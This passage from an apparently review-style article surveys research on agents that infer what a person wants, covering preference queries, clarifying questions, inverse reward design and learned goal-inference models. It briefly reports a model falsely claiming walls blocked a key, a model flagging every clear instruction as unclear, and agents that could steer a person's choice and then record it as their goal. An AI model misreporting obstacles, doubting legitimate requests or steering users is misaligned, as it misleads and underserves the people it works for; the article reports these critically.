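A principal who can't easily state a weight may still know which of two routes they prefer. The usual model of this choice, the Bradley-Terry model, is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 applied to the total rewards of the two routes. The agent can update its belief about the weights just as it did after the principal chose between the mud and the detour. How much it learns depends on which two routes it shows. Suppose the agent gives *w* = 20 a probability of 0.4 and *w* = 2 a probability of 0.6, and the principal prefers a dry detour to the muddy route. If the detour takes ten steps,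 the probability of *w* = 20 rises only to 0.43, because a principal with either weight would probably have chosen it. If the detour takes sixteen steps, the same answer raises the probability to 0.97.

In *Promptable Behaviors* (2024), Hwang, Weihs and colleagues used such choices for an agent that searches simulated houses for an object. Its reward has five weighted parts: finishing quickly, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects and staying safe. The agent trained with randomly chosen weights, so it can change its behaviour as soon as it gets new ones. To learn what a particular principal wants, the researchers estimate the five weights that make the principal's answers most probable, with no further training.

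They also tried showing two groups of routes at a time. All the routes in a group come from the same weights, which makes the difference between, say, a cautious agent and a hurried one easier to see. The researchers compared the inferred weights with weights chosen by experts, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1:

| Evidence | Routes the principal watches | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0 | 0.71 |
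| 50 choices between single routes | 100 | 0.36 |
| 500 choices between single routes | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 25 choices between groups of two | 100 | 0.94 |
| 10 choices between groups of five | 100 | 0.86 |

Grouping the same 100 routes produced much better estimates and required fewer answers. The scores are less impressive than they look, because no weight can be negative. An agent that weighted all five aims equally would score 0.63 against a target that put half its weight on each of two aims.

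Five people then judged which of two routes better suited a described situation, such as searching quietly while a child sleeps. They picked the route made for that situation 65% of the time when its weights came from groups of two, and 55% when they came from 50 choices between single routes, compared with 50% for random picks. When ChatGPT produced the weights from a single written instruction, they picked that route 60% of the time, so writing a sentence can be an easier alternative to making dozens of comparisons.

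### Asking about what a demonstration left out

Demonstrations can leave it unclear whether someone cares about a particular feature of the environment. If their routes pass an obstacle at widely varying distances, they may not care about the obstacle, or they may have been concentrating on something else. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the agent find such ambiguities and ask about them.

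The method relies on people's tendency to be consistent about what they attend to. The agent measures how much each feature varies across ten demonstrations, then compares this with the variation it would expect from someone who was attending to the feature and from someone who wasn't. It names the features that the principal probably neglected and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. It then learns from both sets, treating the new demonstrations as reliable for the named features and the old ones as reliable for the rest.

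One test, GridRobot, uses a 5×5 grid with a goal and an obstacle. The two features are the distances to the goal and the obstacle, and the first demonstrations neglect one of them. An agent that asked targeted questions did as well as one that already knew which feature the principal had neglected. Agents that asked about features at random levelled off at a lower reward. This is an easy case, since with only two features a random question is about the neglected one half the time. Targeted questions also generally helped a simulated robot arm with four features, although the gain depended on which features the demonstrations had neglected.

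Merker and colleagues then asked twelve people to guide a physical robot arm as it carried a mug. Some requests for demonstrations named the neglected feature, some showed the robot's current behaviour and some gave no guidance. Only the requests that named the feature improved the learned reward on average, and only when the agent knew which feature to trust in the new demonstrations. When it treated all demonstrations alike, the reward got slightly worse even after a request that named the feature. Those requests always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether the agent could identify it on its own.

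### Asking which object the principal means

"Find the cabinet" is ambiguous in a house with several cabinets. An agent called AIUTA asks open questions and judges each cabinet separately as it finds it, so it may settle on the first one that roughly fits. In *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the agent first finds about five candidates. It then asks yes/no questions that divide them, such as whether there is a television on top, and discards those that don't match the answer. Each question only has to split the group, not identify a single object. Finding the right cabinet among five equally likely candidates takes an average of 2.4 such questions.

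In simulated houses, with a vision-language model answering as the principal, the results on the largest set of tests were:

| Method | Success | Questions | Length of all answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUTA | 10.5% | 1.2 | 109.5 |
| Collect candidates, then ask open questions | 17.5% | 4.1 | 460.2 |
| Collect candidates, then ask yes/no questions | 23.7% | 2.2 | 4.2 |

About half the improvement over AIUTA came from waiting to collect candidates, and the rest came from asking questions that compare them.

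This method's weakness is that it discards candidates permanently. When one answer in five was wrong, success fell to 17.1%, almost the same as with open questions under similar errors. An agent that kept a probability for each candidate would have lowered it after a wrong answer and could have raised it again later. "I don't know" answers did less damage, because the agent could ask about something else. But most failures (436 of 634) had nothing to do with questions, because the agent never got the right object into its set of candidates.

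Navigation failures like these make it hard to tell how well an agent asks questions, so *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues, 2026) tests this separately. The agent gets a description and a series of images, the last of which shows the intended object. For each image, the agent can say whether it shows the object or ask a question first, and one wrong decision ends the series.

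| Model | Correct decisions | Series without a mistake | Questions per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 89% | 0.96 |
| Light-CoNav | 45% | 33% | 0.20 |
| AIUTA's questioning module | 30% | 20% | 1.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8% | 0.3% | 2.74 |

Zorzi and colleagues made Light-CoNav by training the small Qwen model for this task. The untrained Qwen model asked the most questions and did worst, while the much larger Gemini model asked roughly one question per image and was nearly always right. When the description gave only a category, such as "bed", Light-CoNav tended to decide too soon, without asking, and got only 6% of its decisions right.

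In complete searches with detailed descriptions, Light-CoNav succeeded 10% to 14% of the time and AIUTA 8% to 15%, depending on the set of tests, with 1.3 to 1.7 questions each. Zorzi and colleagues required the agent to stop within 0.25 metres of the object and Kwon and colleagues within 1 metre, so the two studies' success rates aren't comparable.

### What finding out costs

Questions take up the principal's time. Yuan and colleagues' commanders answered about 16 rounds of proposals, which took 21 minutes without explanations, 23 with brief ones and 32 with full ones. The full explanations did not clearly improve what the scouts learned. In Merker and colleagues' study, people reported about the same workload with and without targeted requests for demonstrations, although the researchers had expected the requests to reduce it.

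The form and timing of a question also matter. In a study of 20 people, Kwon and colleagues found that a typical answer took 2.7 seconds for a yes/no question and 9.3 seconds for an open one, and everyone preferred yes/no questions. The difference is smaller than in the token counts because the simulated principal gave much longer answers to open questions than people did. Nearly nine in ten of the people's open answers were three words or fewer. In another study, 14 of 20 people preferred getting all the questions together to being interrupted during the search.

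An agent that waits to ask walks farther. In Kwon and colleagues' successful searches, the shortest possible path was on average about 30% as long as the agent's path, compared with 43% for AIUTA. Searching for five cabinets before asking wastes time if only one or two exist.

Probing could also change what the principal wants. The cooking agent probes by doing the steps that recipes share, which pushes the principal to commit to one recipe. This does no harm if the principal has already decided on stew, but a principal still choosing between stew and salad might pick whichever dish the ingredients on the counter bring to mind. The agent would then record that choice as the principal's goal all along. Proposals and pairs of routes could have a similar effect by drawing attention to some options and leaving out others.

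None of these experiments could have detected such an effect, because the researchers fixed the goal in advance, either by programming it into a simulated principal or by telling participants what to aim for. To measure steering, they would need to let people choose their own meal, pair some with an agent that probes and others with one that only watches, and compare what the two groups cook.

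## What if the stated goal is incomplete, ambiguous or wrong?

A principal can write a reward function or give an instruction instead of demonstrating what they want, but the stated objective may differ from the intended one. They may leave something out, use words that fit several goals, or misjudge how the agent will respond. An agent that follows the statement literally cannot detect the mismatch. Several researchers have therefore built agents that treat a stated objective as evidence about the intended one, just as earlier agents treated a step east.

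### A written reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who wants a machine to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function for those and tests it on maps that contain nothing else. The machine then encounters lava. Alice never considered lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary value, and a machine that maximises the function may drive into it.

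Inverse reward design assumes that Alice chose her function because it produced good behaviour on the maps she had in mind. If *w*\* stands for the weights she really wants, *w̃* for the weights she wrote and *M* for the training map, then

*P*(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M*) ∝ exp(β × the true reward the agent can expect on *M* if it follows *w̃*)

This is the Boltzmann rule again, except that Alice chooses a reward function instead of a step, and β measures how good she is at designing one.

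Suppose the training map has a six-step route across three grass cells and a ten-step detour on dirt, and each step has a penalty of 1. Alice writes an extra penalty of 5 for each grass cell, so the agent takes the detour. It would have done the same if she had written 2 or 20, so the formula gives all three numbers the same probability, whatever her true penalty is. The agent therefore shouldn't assume that her true penalty is 5. It learns only that Alice probably prefers the detour, which makes a true penalty above 4/3 more likely.

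To apply Bayes' rule, the agent also has to consider how it would have behaved under every other function Alice could have written. That usually means solving too many planning problems, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses a random sample of the possible functions. In the other, the agent calculates how it would behave on the training map under Alice's function, treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and applies Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method.

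### Why the agent goes round the lava

Since the training maps contain no lava, any value for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. Alice's function therefore provides no evidence about lava's value, and the agent's belief about it stays at the prior. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to values of −10, 0 and +10 per cell. On a new map, the agent can take a six-step route with two steps through lava, or a ten-step detour. The mean value of lava is 0, so an agent that acts on the mean takes the shorter route through it.

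Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent sample reward functions from its belief and look for the route with the best worst-case score. The lava route could score as low as −26, while the detour scores −10 whatever lava is worth, so the agent takes the detour. The inference identifies which weights are uncertain, and the planning rule makes the agent cautious about them.

Shifting the zero point of the features can change which route is best under worst-case planning, but not which is best on average. Of the zero points the researchers tried, the average features of the training map worked best, which encourages the agent to keep to familiar terrain. Assuming the worst at each step separately also helped, because a small sample of reward functions may not include one that is bad for every kind of cell.

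The tests used simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. The cautious agent entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward function literally. In another test, two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave different readings for lava, one reporting grass and the other a target. The literal agent could head for those cells, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors identified. In a harder version, the agent had no lava indicator, only 50 measurements of each cell. Every method did much worse when the reward function relied on a classifier that had to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was likely to mistake some lava for a target.

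The same caution makes the agent avoid unfamiliar terrain that is good. If the terrain is worth +10 per cell, taking the detour gives up 24 points. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a cautious policy as one that keeps to states whose reward varies little across the sampled functions. Applied strictly, that rule could exclude even terrain that is certainly good, if it is unclear how good. The agent can also be cautious only about possibilities that its prior includes. Alice was imaginary, and the researchers supplied her reward functions, so the tests don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula models.

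### One reward function for each map

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested the approach with people. Designers normally look for one reward function that works on all their training maps, and changing a weight to fix one map can spoil another. In this study, people could write a separate function for each map. The agent calculates how probable each function is under a candidate objective and multiplies these probabilities together, as it does for successive steps. A person can therefore set the grass penalty to 5 on one map and 2 on the next without contradicting themselves, as long as one objective makes both resulting routes good.

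In the first study, 30 people used sliders to set the weights for coloured terrain on five grids. In the second, 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Everyone tried both methods. Averaged over the two studies, designing separate functions took 51% less time and led to 70% less regret in new environments, and people rated it 85% higher for ease of use.

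Some of this gain might have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from dividing up the work. To check, Ratner and colleagues applied the same kind of inference to the single functions. Separate design still led to significantly lower regret in both studies.

In further tests on grids, separate design had the greatest advantage when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. The two methods performed about equally with only two kinds, because there was little to trade off, and with all five, because people had to set every weight on every map. The time saving was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. People took longer on maps that only a narrow range of weights could solve, but these maps led to lower regret because the right weights for them narrow down the objective more.

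The researchers showed the participants the desired route and asked them to find weights that produced it, so the participants didn't have to decide what they wanted. They also didn't have to predict the agent's behaviour, because they could see what it would do with each setting.

### Goals that rest on a wrong prediction

Outside such a study, people often have to make that prediction, and Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue that wrong predictions are a basic reason people misstate goals. *Goal Alignment*, their paper, defines a goal as a set of facts that should be true at the end, to separate this problem from the difficulty of choosing numerical rewards. A stated goal is *misaligned* if some plan would achieve it without achieving the true goal.

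In one example, a person asks a household robot for tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, so the quickest plan makes bad tea. The person also says they expect the robot to fetch a ladder, climb it, get the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can simulate this plan using the person's mistaken beliefs about what it can do. At the end of the simulation, there is tea, the tea comes from good leaves, and the robot has used a ladder. The true goal must include the tea and may include either of the other facts.

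If the robot can make all the expected facts true, it doesn't need to know which ones matter. Otherwise it asks about them one at a time. To decide which to ask about first, it estimates how likely each fact *f* is to be part of the goal, using a probability proportional to

exp(−β × |length of the person's plan − length of the best plan that also achieves *f*|)

where the best plan is the best one in the person's picture of the robot. Fetching a ladder is a waste of effort for someone who would accept any tea, but it makes sense for someone who wants good leaves, so the length of the plan is a clue.

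Mechergui and Sreedharan tried this on 25 standard planning problems, deleting one fact from each goal and some of the rules from the simulated person's beliefs about the agent. In 13 of the problems, the agent could achieve everything the person expected and asked no questions. In the other 12, it often asked many of the possible questions, averaging 29 of 55 in one problem and 6.4 of 7 in another. The agent also knew exactly what the person's mistaken beliefs were, which a real assistant would have to infer.

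### Steps the principal thinks unavoidable

In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2026), Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues study requirements that people leave out because they can't imagine the agent failing to meet them. For example, a tourist who wants to see the city centre asks only for a route to a museum, because they expect to walk through the centre on the way. An efficient guide takes them by metro, which they didn't know about, and they don't see the centre.

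The method looks for *bottlenecks*, states that every route to the goal passes through. Suppose a five-by-five grid has a wall down the middle column, with the start in the bottom left corner and the goal in the bottom right. The principal thinks the only gap is at the top, so every route they can imagine passes through it and takes at least twelve steps. The agent knows about another gap at the bottom that allows a four-step route. The instruction "Go to the bottom right corner" doesn't show whether the principal wants the agent to pass through the top gap, perhaps to check something there, or just thought there was no other way.

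If the agent can pass through every bottleneck the principal might have in mind, it does so without asking questions. Here it would walk twelve steps instead of four. If something blocks the top gap, the agent has to ask whether going there matters, and if the answer is yes, no plan can satisfy the principal. Tulli and colleagues prove that asking about unreachable bottlenecks first never increases the expected number of questions. However, their method penalizes questions far more than steps, so the agent takes the eight extra steps rather than ask, even when the principal doesn't care about the top gap.

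On eight-by-eight mazes, this strategy needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for an agent that asked about every bottleneck. On a map of the same size divided into four rooms, both needed 3.2. The calculations took about five minutes per map, and the agent needed a set of models of the world that the principal might have. In a separate study, 37 of 54 people preferred a robot that asked one well-chosen question to one that asked 5 or 22, depending on the task. This shows that people dislike being questioned at length, but it doesn't show that the robot could guess their own unstated wishes, because the researchers had scripted those.

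### Combining words with movement

Most people give instructions in ordinary language and often rely on their actions to make the meaning clear. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, studied such instructions on an existing two-player version of the Doors, Keys and Gems grid. The principal wants one of four gems, and the agent can fetch keys and unlock doors. The principal might say "Can you pass me the red key?" when the map has three red keys.

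For each gem, the agent works out a joint plan for both players. It assumes that the principal follows this plan approximately, by the Boltzmann rule, and sometimes mentions a few of the important steps to come. A language model estimates how likely someone would be to use the observed words for those steps. The agent then updates its belief:

belief in a gem ∝ prior × probability of the movement under its plan × probability of the words under its plan

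Suppose a yellow gem and a blue gem are at first equally likely to be the principal's goal. The principal walks left, which has a probability of 0.7 under the yellow gem's plan and 0.2 under the blue gem's. The principal also asks for a red key, which has a probability of 0.3 under the yellow gem's plan and 0.1 under the blue gem's. The movement alone would raise the probability of yellow to 0.78, and the request alone to 0.75. Together they raise it to 0.91, and the yellow gem's plan also shows which red key to fetch.

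The agent must not count its own behaviour as evidence of the principal's goal. Each joint plan includes moves for the agent, so an agent that has been standing still could otherwise conclude that the principal wants a gem that requires no help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the agent's belief only on what the principal does and says.

When choosing how to help, the agent minimises the expected cost over all the gems that remain plausible. If the principal asks for one red key but needs two, it brings both. If the principal asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it can choose the one that leads to both of the likely gems. The researchers compared this agent with simpler ones on 30 problems, and with the judgements of 100 people:

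| Method | Probability given to the true gem | Share of chosen help that was right |
|---|---|---|
| Words and movement | 0.74 | 97% |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% |
| Movement only | 0.31 | 43% |
| Literal reading, least effort | not applicable | 65% |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% |
| People | 0.67 | 83% |

Movement alone was almost useless, since a random guess among four gems would already give the true one a probability of 0.25. This is partly because the researchers chose problems that varied in how much the words and the movement revealed, and allowed only one instruction per problem because more would have made the goal obvious. The results show that the agent can combine incomplete clues, but not how often people's clues are incomplete in this way. GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, saw only the last frame of each animation and had no worked examples, so this wasn't a strong test of what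 language models could do.

### Language models as instruction followers

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, gave language models a better chance. They adapted 16 of the same grids into 20 scenarios for a task they call *Instruction Inference*, in which a simulated principal moves and then gives an instruction. Eight of the instructions are clear, six are incomplete, and six are ambiguous, with more than one plausible reading. The agent must work out which gem the principal wants, choose its own actions and predict the principal's next steps.

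The researchers tested three models with two prompts. The basic prompt explained the rules and walked through two problems. The extended prompt had seven examples of step-by-step reasoning and extra advice, such as to infer the desired gem from the principal's movement. Fifty-two students each did ten scenarios after receiving nearly the same information as in the basic prompt. In the table, "intent" is how often the agent found the right gem, "actions" is the share of its own actions that were optimal, and "plan" is how often the whole plan, including the principal's steps, was in the right order.

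| Agent | Intent | Actions | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 50% | 55% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, extended prompt | 85% | 93% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, basic prompt | 60% | 74% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1, extended prompt | 80% | 74% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B, basic prompt | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-27B, extended prompt | 30% | 51% | 30% |
| People | 80% | 86% | 71% |

With the extended prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as people, and GPT-4o beat people on intent by about one scenario in 20. The basic prompt gives a fairer comparison because it leaves out the seven reasoning examples, which people didn't get either. With that prompt, all three models scored lower than people on every measure in the table.

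In the scenario people found hardest, the principal asked, "Can you go get the red key?" One red key was accessible and the other was behind a blue door. The principal was heading for a blue key, so the sensible plan was to fetch the accessible red key and let the principal open both doors. Only 56% of people identified the right goal, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both identified it with the extended prompt. In another scenario, the principal asked for a red key but needed two. DeepSeek-R1 brought one and wrongly reported that walls blocked access to the other.

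The models also had to classify each instruction as clear or unclear. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o called all 20 unclear. It therefore caught every incomplete or ambiguous instruction, but it also wrongly flagged the eight clear ones, and an assistant that doubted every clear request would soon annoy its users. The extended prompt reduced these false alarms to five.

Newer models have superseded all three, so these scores don't reliably show what language models can do now. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language-model agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every trial on a simpler grid. But the prompt stated the goal, so the agent did not have to infer it. Objects that looked like goals but had no use in the task still influenced its behaviour, possibly because keys usually mean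 progress in games. An agent with this habit could misread a principal who had no use for a key. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the inference harder. The agent sees only a five-by-five window of a nine-by-nine grid, and has to work out both what the grid contains and what the principal wants.

### Goals that aren't on a list

Doors, Keys and Gems has a handful of possible goals, but a person in a kitchen could be making almost any dish. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to propose candidate goals. The principal states a preference, such as "something sweet and healthy", and starts cooking. After each action, the model adds dishes that now seem plausible, drops those that don't, and scores the ones that remain. The agent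 then looks a few steps ahead and chooses an action that fits the likely dishes and the stated preferences. It can also ask a question when it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting.

The researchers ran 967 simulated trials in which the principal was making one of 30 recipes but the agent didn't have the list. These are the results with a small language model, where "right dish" is the share of time steps at which the agent's first guess was correct:

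| Method | Right dish | Mistaken steps per meal |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 50% | 11.8 |
| Language model choosing each step | 56% | 13.1 |
| Ma and colleagues' dialogue method | 57% | 13.4 |
| Actions and language | 58% | 4.9 |
| Actions, language and questions | 75% | 4.1 |

Without questions, combining actions and language hardly improved the agent's first guess. However, the agent ranked the right dish in its top three 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the dialogue method, and made far fewer mistakes. It could probably help with steps that its leading candidates shared, even when it ranked those candidates in the wrong order. Some of the improvement may also come from planning ahead, which the dialogue method doesn't do. The large gain in identifying the dish came from asking roughly two questions per meal.

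Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found a much larger benefit from combining words with movement. One likely reason is that a request for a particular key and a walk towards a particular door can rule out different gems. In the cooking task, the word "healthy" and the act of fetching vegetables leave mostly the same dishes possible. The fixed list of gems also helps. When Ghose and colleagues gave their agent the list of 30 recipes, its mistakes without questions fell from 4.9 to 1.9 per meal.

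The simulated cooks never made a mistake or changed their minds. In three demonstrations with a physical robot arm, the participants were members of the research group who hadn't worked on the project. One asked for "something quick" and began making a smoothie, and the robot started blending before all the ingredients were in.

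## Can a trained network infer goals without a hand-built model?

Inverse planning can be slow because it needs a plan for every candidate objective, and Ghose and colleagues note that most methods also assume a fixed list of candidates. To avoid these limits, researchers have tried replacing parts of the hand-built model with neural networks. Some keep Bayes' rule and use a network only to supply its probabilities, while others train a network to infer goals directly from behaviour.

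### Asking a language model for the probabilities

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, kept the most structure. In their system, LAIP, a language model proposes hypotheses about what the principal wants and judges how likely the principal would be to take each available action under each hypothesis. An ordinary program then applies Bayes' rule to these likelihoods.

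They tested it on a small map of connected rooms with a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. The restaurants are nearly always open, but the principal can see whether a restaurant is open only from certain rooms. In one case, the principal starts in sight of the open Chinese restaurant, walks on until the Japanese one comes into view, finds it closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that the principal likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican.

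GPT-4o had written 20 hypotheses, each of which started with a probability of 5%. By the end of the walk, LAIP gave the correct hypothesis 48%. When GPT-4o estimated the probabilities directly, it gave that hypothesis 1.2%, below the initial 5%. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 12%. In another version, where the principal turned back even though the Japanese restaurant was open, LAIP correctly reduced the same hypothesis to 0.3%.

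Over ten different walks, LAIP's beliefs with GPT-4o correlated at 0.94 with those of an exact Bayesian model. Leaving the arithmetic to a program was important for weaker language models. All seven language models tested produced beliefs that correlated significantly with the exact ones when the program did the update, but only three did when they did the update themselves.

Language models that judge goals in one go can also fail to use new evidence. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each model was given a list of possible goals and some or all of the principal's actions. GPT-4o ranked the right goal first, or tied for first, 44% of the time when given a tenth of the actions and 45% when given all of them. GPT-5.4 improved from 47% to 79%. A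 conventional method, which counts how many of each goal's necessary steps the principal has taken, improved from 45% to 99%. The language models had to give their scores before explaining them, which may have lowered their accuracy, and stronger models have appeared since.

LAIP can also work without a prepared list. In one story, a woman tries to infer a colleague's favourite food from four meals, but at three of them illness, location or availability keeps the colleague from eating what she likes. LAIP assigned a 37% probability to the colleague's real tastes, Thai and Indian food, compared with 5% for the language model alone, which mostly inferred that she liked plain food. A single story shows only that the method can work.

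LAIP queries the language model separately for every hypothesis at every step, so it solves the problem of listing hypotheses better than the problem of speed. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a similar method for a robot and a person who see a construction task from different viewpoints. Its language model predicts what the person would do under each possible goal, then compares the predictions with what the person did.

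### Learning a person's habits

People often have habits that a planner doesn't account for. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes someone who leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. The walk to the store takes equally long whether they go north or east first, but this person likes to go north, through a park. If a planner treats all the shortest routes alike, a first step east doesn't help it tell which place the person is heading for, because that step is an equally good start for both. Suppose that on earlier walks the person started east on one in ten trips to the store and half of their trips to work. A step east then raises the probability of work from 0.5 to 0.83.

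GRAIL learns these habits by imitation. For each goal, it trains a network on recordings of someone going there, so that the network predicts the action they would take in each state. Given a new trajectory of *T* steps, it compares each network's predictions with what the principal did:

score for a goal = −(1/*T*) × sum over steps of (predicted action − observed action)²

The agent chooses the goal with the highest score, without any planning.

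The researchers recreated the park example on a 9×9 grid, with goals in the upper and lower right. The simulated principal always went north and then east to the upper goal, and east and then south to the lower one. Given between 20% and 40% of the path, GRAIL identified the goal every time. GRAQL, which uses reinforcement learning to find a good route to each goal, did no better than guessing.

This comparison makes planning look worse than it is. A planner with every shortest route would identify a step north as a mistake for someone going to the lower goal. In training, GRAQL had mostly followed routes that began by going east, which probably explains why it didn't treat the step north as evidence against the lower goal.

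In another test, the principal made pointless turns before every action. With six possible goals and 30% of the path visible, three versions of GRAIL scored between 0.77 and 0.84, where 1 is perfect, and GRAQL scored 0.57. With two goals and 10% of the path visible, GRAQL scored 0.83 and the best version of GRAIL scored 0.80. Each goal had only three test trajectories, so small differences mean little.

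GRAIL's simplest version needed seven recordings and about five seconds of training per goal, compared with about 300 seconds for GRAQL. But someone has to label each recording with its goal, and adding a goal means collecting more recordings and training another network.

### Separating desires, beliefs and destinations

A single network can instead learn from many principals. Rabinowitz and colleagues built an early example, ToMnet, in 2018. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) describes how it learned to infer the goals of many simulated agents from their trajectories in gridworlds. It could also recognise when an agent was acting on a false belief. But its internal numbers don't correspond to separate beliefs and desires, so a designer can't easily find out what it would predict if the principal wanted something else.

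Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a network with separate parts for these. Their map is a set of connected points with 24 possible destinations, four for each of six activities, such as studying or getting food. A simulated principal chooses an activity, picks a place for it that they believe is open, and takes nearly the shortest route there. All the places are open, but a principal may wrongly believe that up to five are closed.

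One part of the network infers the principal's desires from ten earlier trips. Another compares those with five recent trips to infer which places the principal thinks are closed. If someone has stopped going to a favourite café, for example, they may believe it has shut. The last part combines the inferred desires and beliefs with the current path to predict the destination, which the researchers treat as the principal's intention. The simulator supplies the correct desires, beliefs and destinations during training, but afterwards the network receives only trajectories.

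After a tenth of the path, the network's first guess was right 14% of the time. A random guess would be right 4% of the time, and always naming the place the principal visits most would be right 12% of the time. Accuracy then rose as the network saw more:

| Share of path seen | Network that sees only the current path | Structured network | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28% | 36% | 35% |
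| 90% | 51% | 59% | 68% |
| 100% | 44% | 56% | 93% |

Halfway through a trip, the path usually still fits several of the 24 destinations. Inverse planning reached only 35% at that point, even with a good model of how these principals move, so the structured network's 36% may be close to the best possible.

At the end of the path, the principal is standing at the destination, so most of the remaining errors come from the network. It averages its encodings of all the steps, which dilutes the final position, and it has no signal that the trip is over. Doering and colleagues think this is also why accuracy fell slightly between 90% and 100% of the path. Inverse planning did much better because a nearly shortest route ending at one place is unlikely under any other goal.

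The network did about as well with principals it had not seen in training, getting 57% right at the end. It has not been tested on another map, and its list of 24 destinations is fixed.

### Rewarding goals that explain the actions

Recordings of real people don't come with their desires and beliefs written down. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a multimodal language model, one that accepts images as well as text, without any such labels. The model looks at what the principal has done so far and proposes several goals, giving each a probability *qᵢ*. Its reward is

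*R* = Σ *qᵢ* [log *P*(actions | goal *i*) + log *P*(goal *i*)] − Σ *qᵢ* log *qᵢ*

The first sum is higher when the model gives more probability to goals that are plausible in advance and make the observed actions likely. The second, including its minus sign, is the *entropy* of the model's answer, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. For a given set of proposed goals, Bayes' rule gives the best possible answer.

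The earlier example with goals A and B shows why. After one step east, the actions have a probability of 0.71 under A and 0.44 under B, and each goal has a prior of 0.5. Giving A and B their Bayesian probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 yields a reward of −0.55. An even split yields −0.58, and complete certainty in A yields −1.03. Without the entropy term, complete certainty in A would yield the highest reward, so training would make the model overconfident.

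The method still needs a source for *P*(actions | goal). In the grid experiments, a hand-built planner provides it during training, and the model learns to approximate the planner's estimates, then works without the planner. In a simulated household, where planning for every possible goal would be too hard, a larger language model estimates both *P*(actions | goal) and how plausible each goal is.

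The grid has 10 by 10 cells, up to 20 obstacles and eight coloured objects. The principal wants to put two particular objects together, which gives 28 possible pairs, and carries the nearer one to the other. In the first test, the model saw part of the principal's path and chose between two answers to a question about the goal. The results include AutoToM, which uses a language model to build a model of the principal and then performs inverse planning with it:

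| Method | Correct answers | Computation, in trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 38% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | not published |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | not published |
| AutoToM with Qwen3-VL-4B | 49% | 344 |
| AutoToM with GPT-5.2 | 57% | not published |
| MindZero with Qwen3-VL-4B | 95% | 3.6 |

Training made a small model more accurate than much larger ones, using about a hundredth of the computation AutoToM needed with the same model. But MindZero was trained on 800 similar grids, while the others had no training on the task. The results also don't show that MindZero beats inverse planning with a good planner, because AutoToM had to rely on a language model's judgements and Zhang and colleagues didn't test the planner used in MindZero's training. That planner could probably check all 28 pairs on such a small map.

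In the second test, an agent used the model's guesses to help a simulated principal. MindZero gave a speed-up of 23.0% or 24.5%, depending on the size of the model, meaning that the principal took that much longer alone. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speed-up, because their guesses kept changing and the agent kept turning round before it could pick anything up. Some of MindZero's advantage may come from a hint that only its instructions included, that the principal goes to the nearest object first.

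The human study used the simulated household instead of the grid. Twelve students did four tasks, such as setting a table, alone and with different assistants. MindZero gave an average speed-up of 19.7%, compared with 2.6% for the same small model without the training. Gemini 3 Flash gave 23.4%, but with so few people the difference from MindZero was not significant. The study supports using a small trained model in place of a much larger one, but it doesn't show that the grid version works with people.

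### What training gains and loses

Training speeds up inference most when one network can handle many goals. MindZero infers the goal in a single pass, while GRAIL runs one network per goal, though each run is quick. GRAIL and Doering and colleagues' network can identify only goals on their training lists, but LAIP can identify others, as can MindZero to some extent. MindZero's household version generates its own combinations of objects and places, but its instructions limit it to five kinds of task.

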